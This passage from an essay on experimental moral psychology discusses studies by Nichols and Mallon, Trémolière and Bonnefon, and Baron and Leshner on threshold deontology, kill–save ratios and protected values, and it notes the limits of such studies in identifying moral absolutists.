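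Nichols and Mallon then asked participants about killing one person to prevent the release of a virus that could kill billions. They asked whether the killing broke a moral rule and whether it was wrong, all things considered. Many people answered that it broke a rule but was not wrong. These answers fit threshold deontology better than consequentialism or strict absolutism. A consequentialist would have little reason to say that the killing broke a moral rule, and a strict absolutist would have called it wrong. But a consequentialist could also use "broke a moral rule" to mean that the killer broke a rule most people accept.

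In *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism* (2014), Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon varied how many lives would be saved by killing one person. Some participants had to decide under time pressure or while keeping something else in mind. These conditions made participants less willing to accept the killing when it would save only a few people. When it would save 500, more people accepted it and the conditions no longer mattered. So large numbers do change people's verdicts, and people don't seem to need a long calculation to take them into account.

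An average can hide what individuals believe, so inferring a threshold from such results, as Cook proposed, can mislead. Suppose a third of participants would kill one person to save 10, another third would do so only to save 1,000, and the rest never would. If a researcher asks about 10, then 100, then 1,000 lives, the share who accept the killing will be 33%, 33% and 67%. Nobody in this group holds the average threshold, and a third have no threshold at all.

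In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner studied protected values, which people claim they would not trade for any benefit. One example is a refusal to destroy natural resources. When the researchers asked participants to think of cases in which the benefits would be great enough to justify violating such a value, some stopped claiming the value was absolute. Participants were also willing to accept a small amount of harm to a protected value, or a small chance of harm, if the benefit was large enough.

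Baron and Leshner concluded that people often hold these values less firmly than they say. Many people who say "never" may not have thought of an extreme case, which supports critics who believe ordinary absolutes contain unstated exceptions. People's willingness to accept a small chance of harm is weaker evidence, because almost every absolutist has to allow some risk of breaking her rules.

Anscombe would not have been impressed by the change of mind either, since the experiment invited the temptation that she thought strict prohibitions should prevent. A consequentialist can answer that beliefs which disappear after a few minutes' thought deserved little confidence. To decide between these views, we need to know whether thinking of counterexamples improves or corrupts people's judgment, and we can't learn this by counting how many people changed their minds.

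Such studies are also limited in how well they can identify absolutists. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save a million may be an absolutist, or may have a threshold of two million. Researchers can raise the number, but the answers will become less informative because few people can picture the difference between a million deaths and two million.
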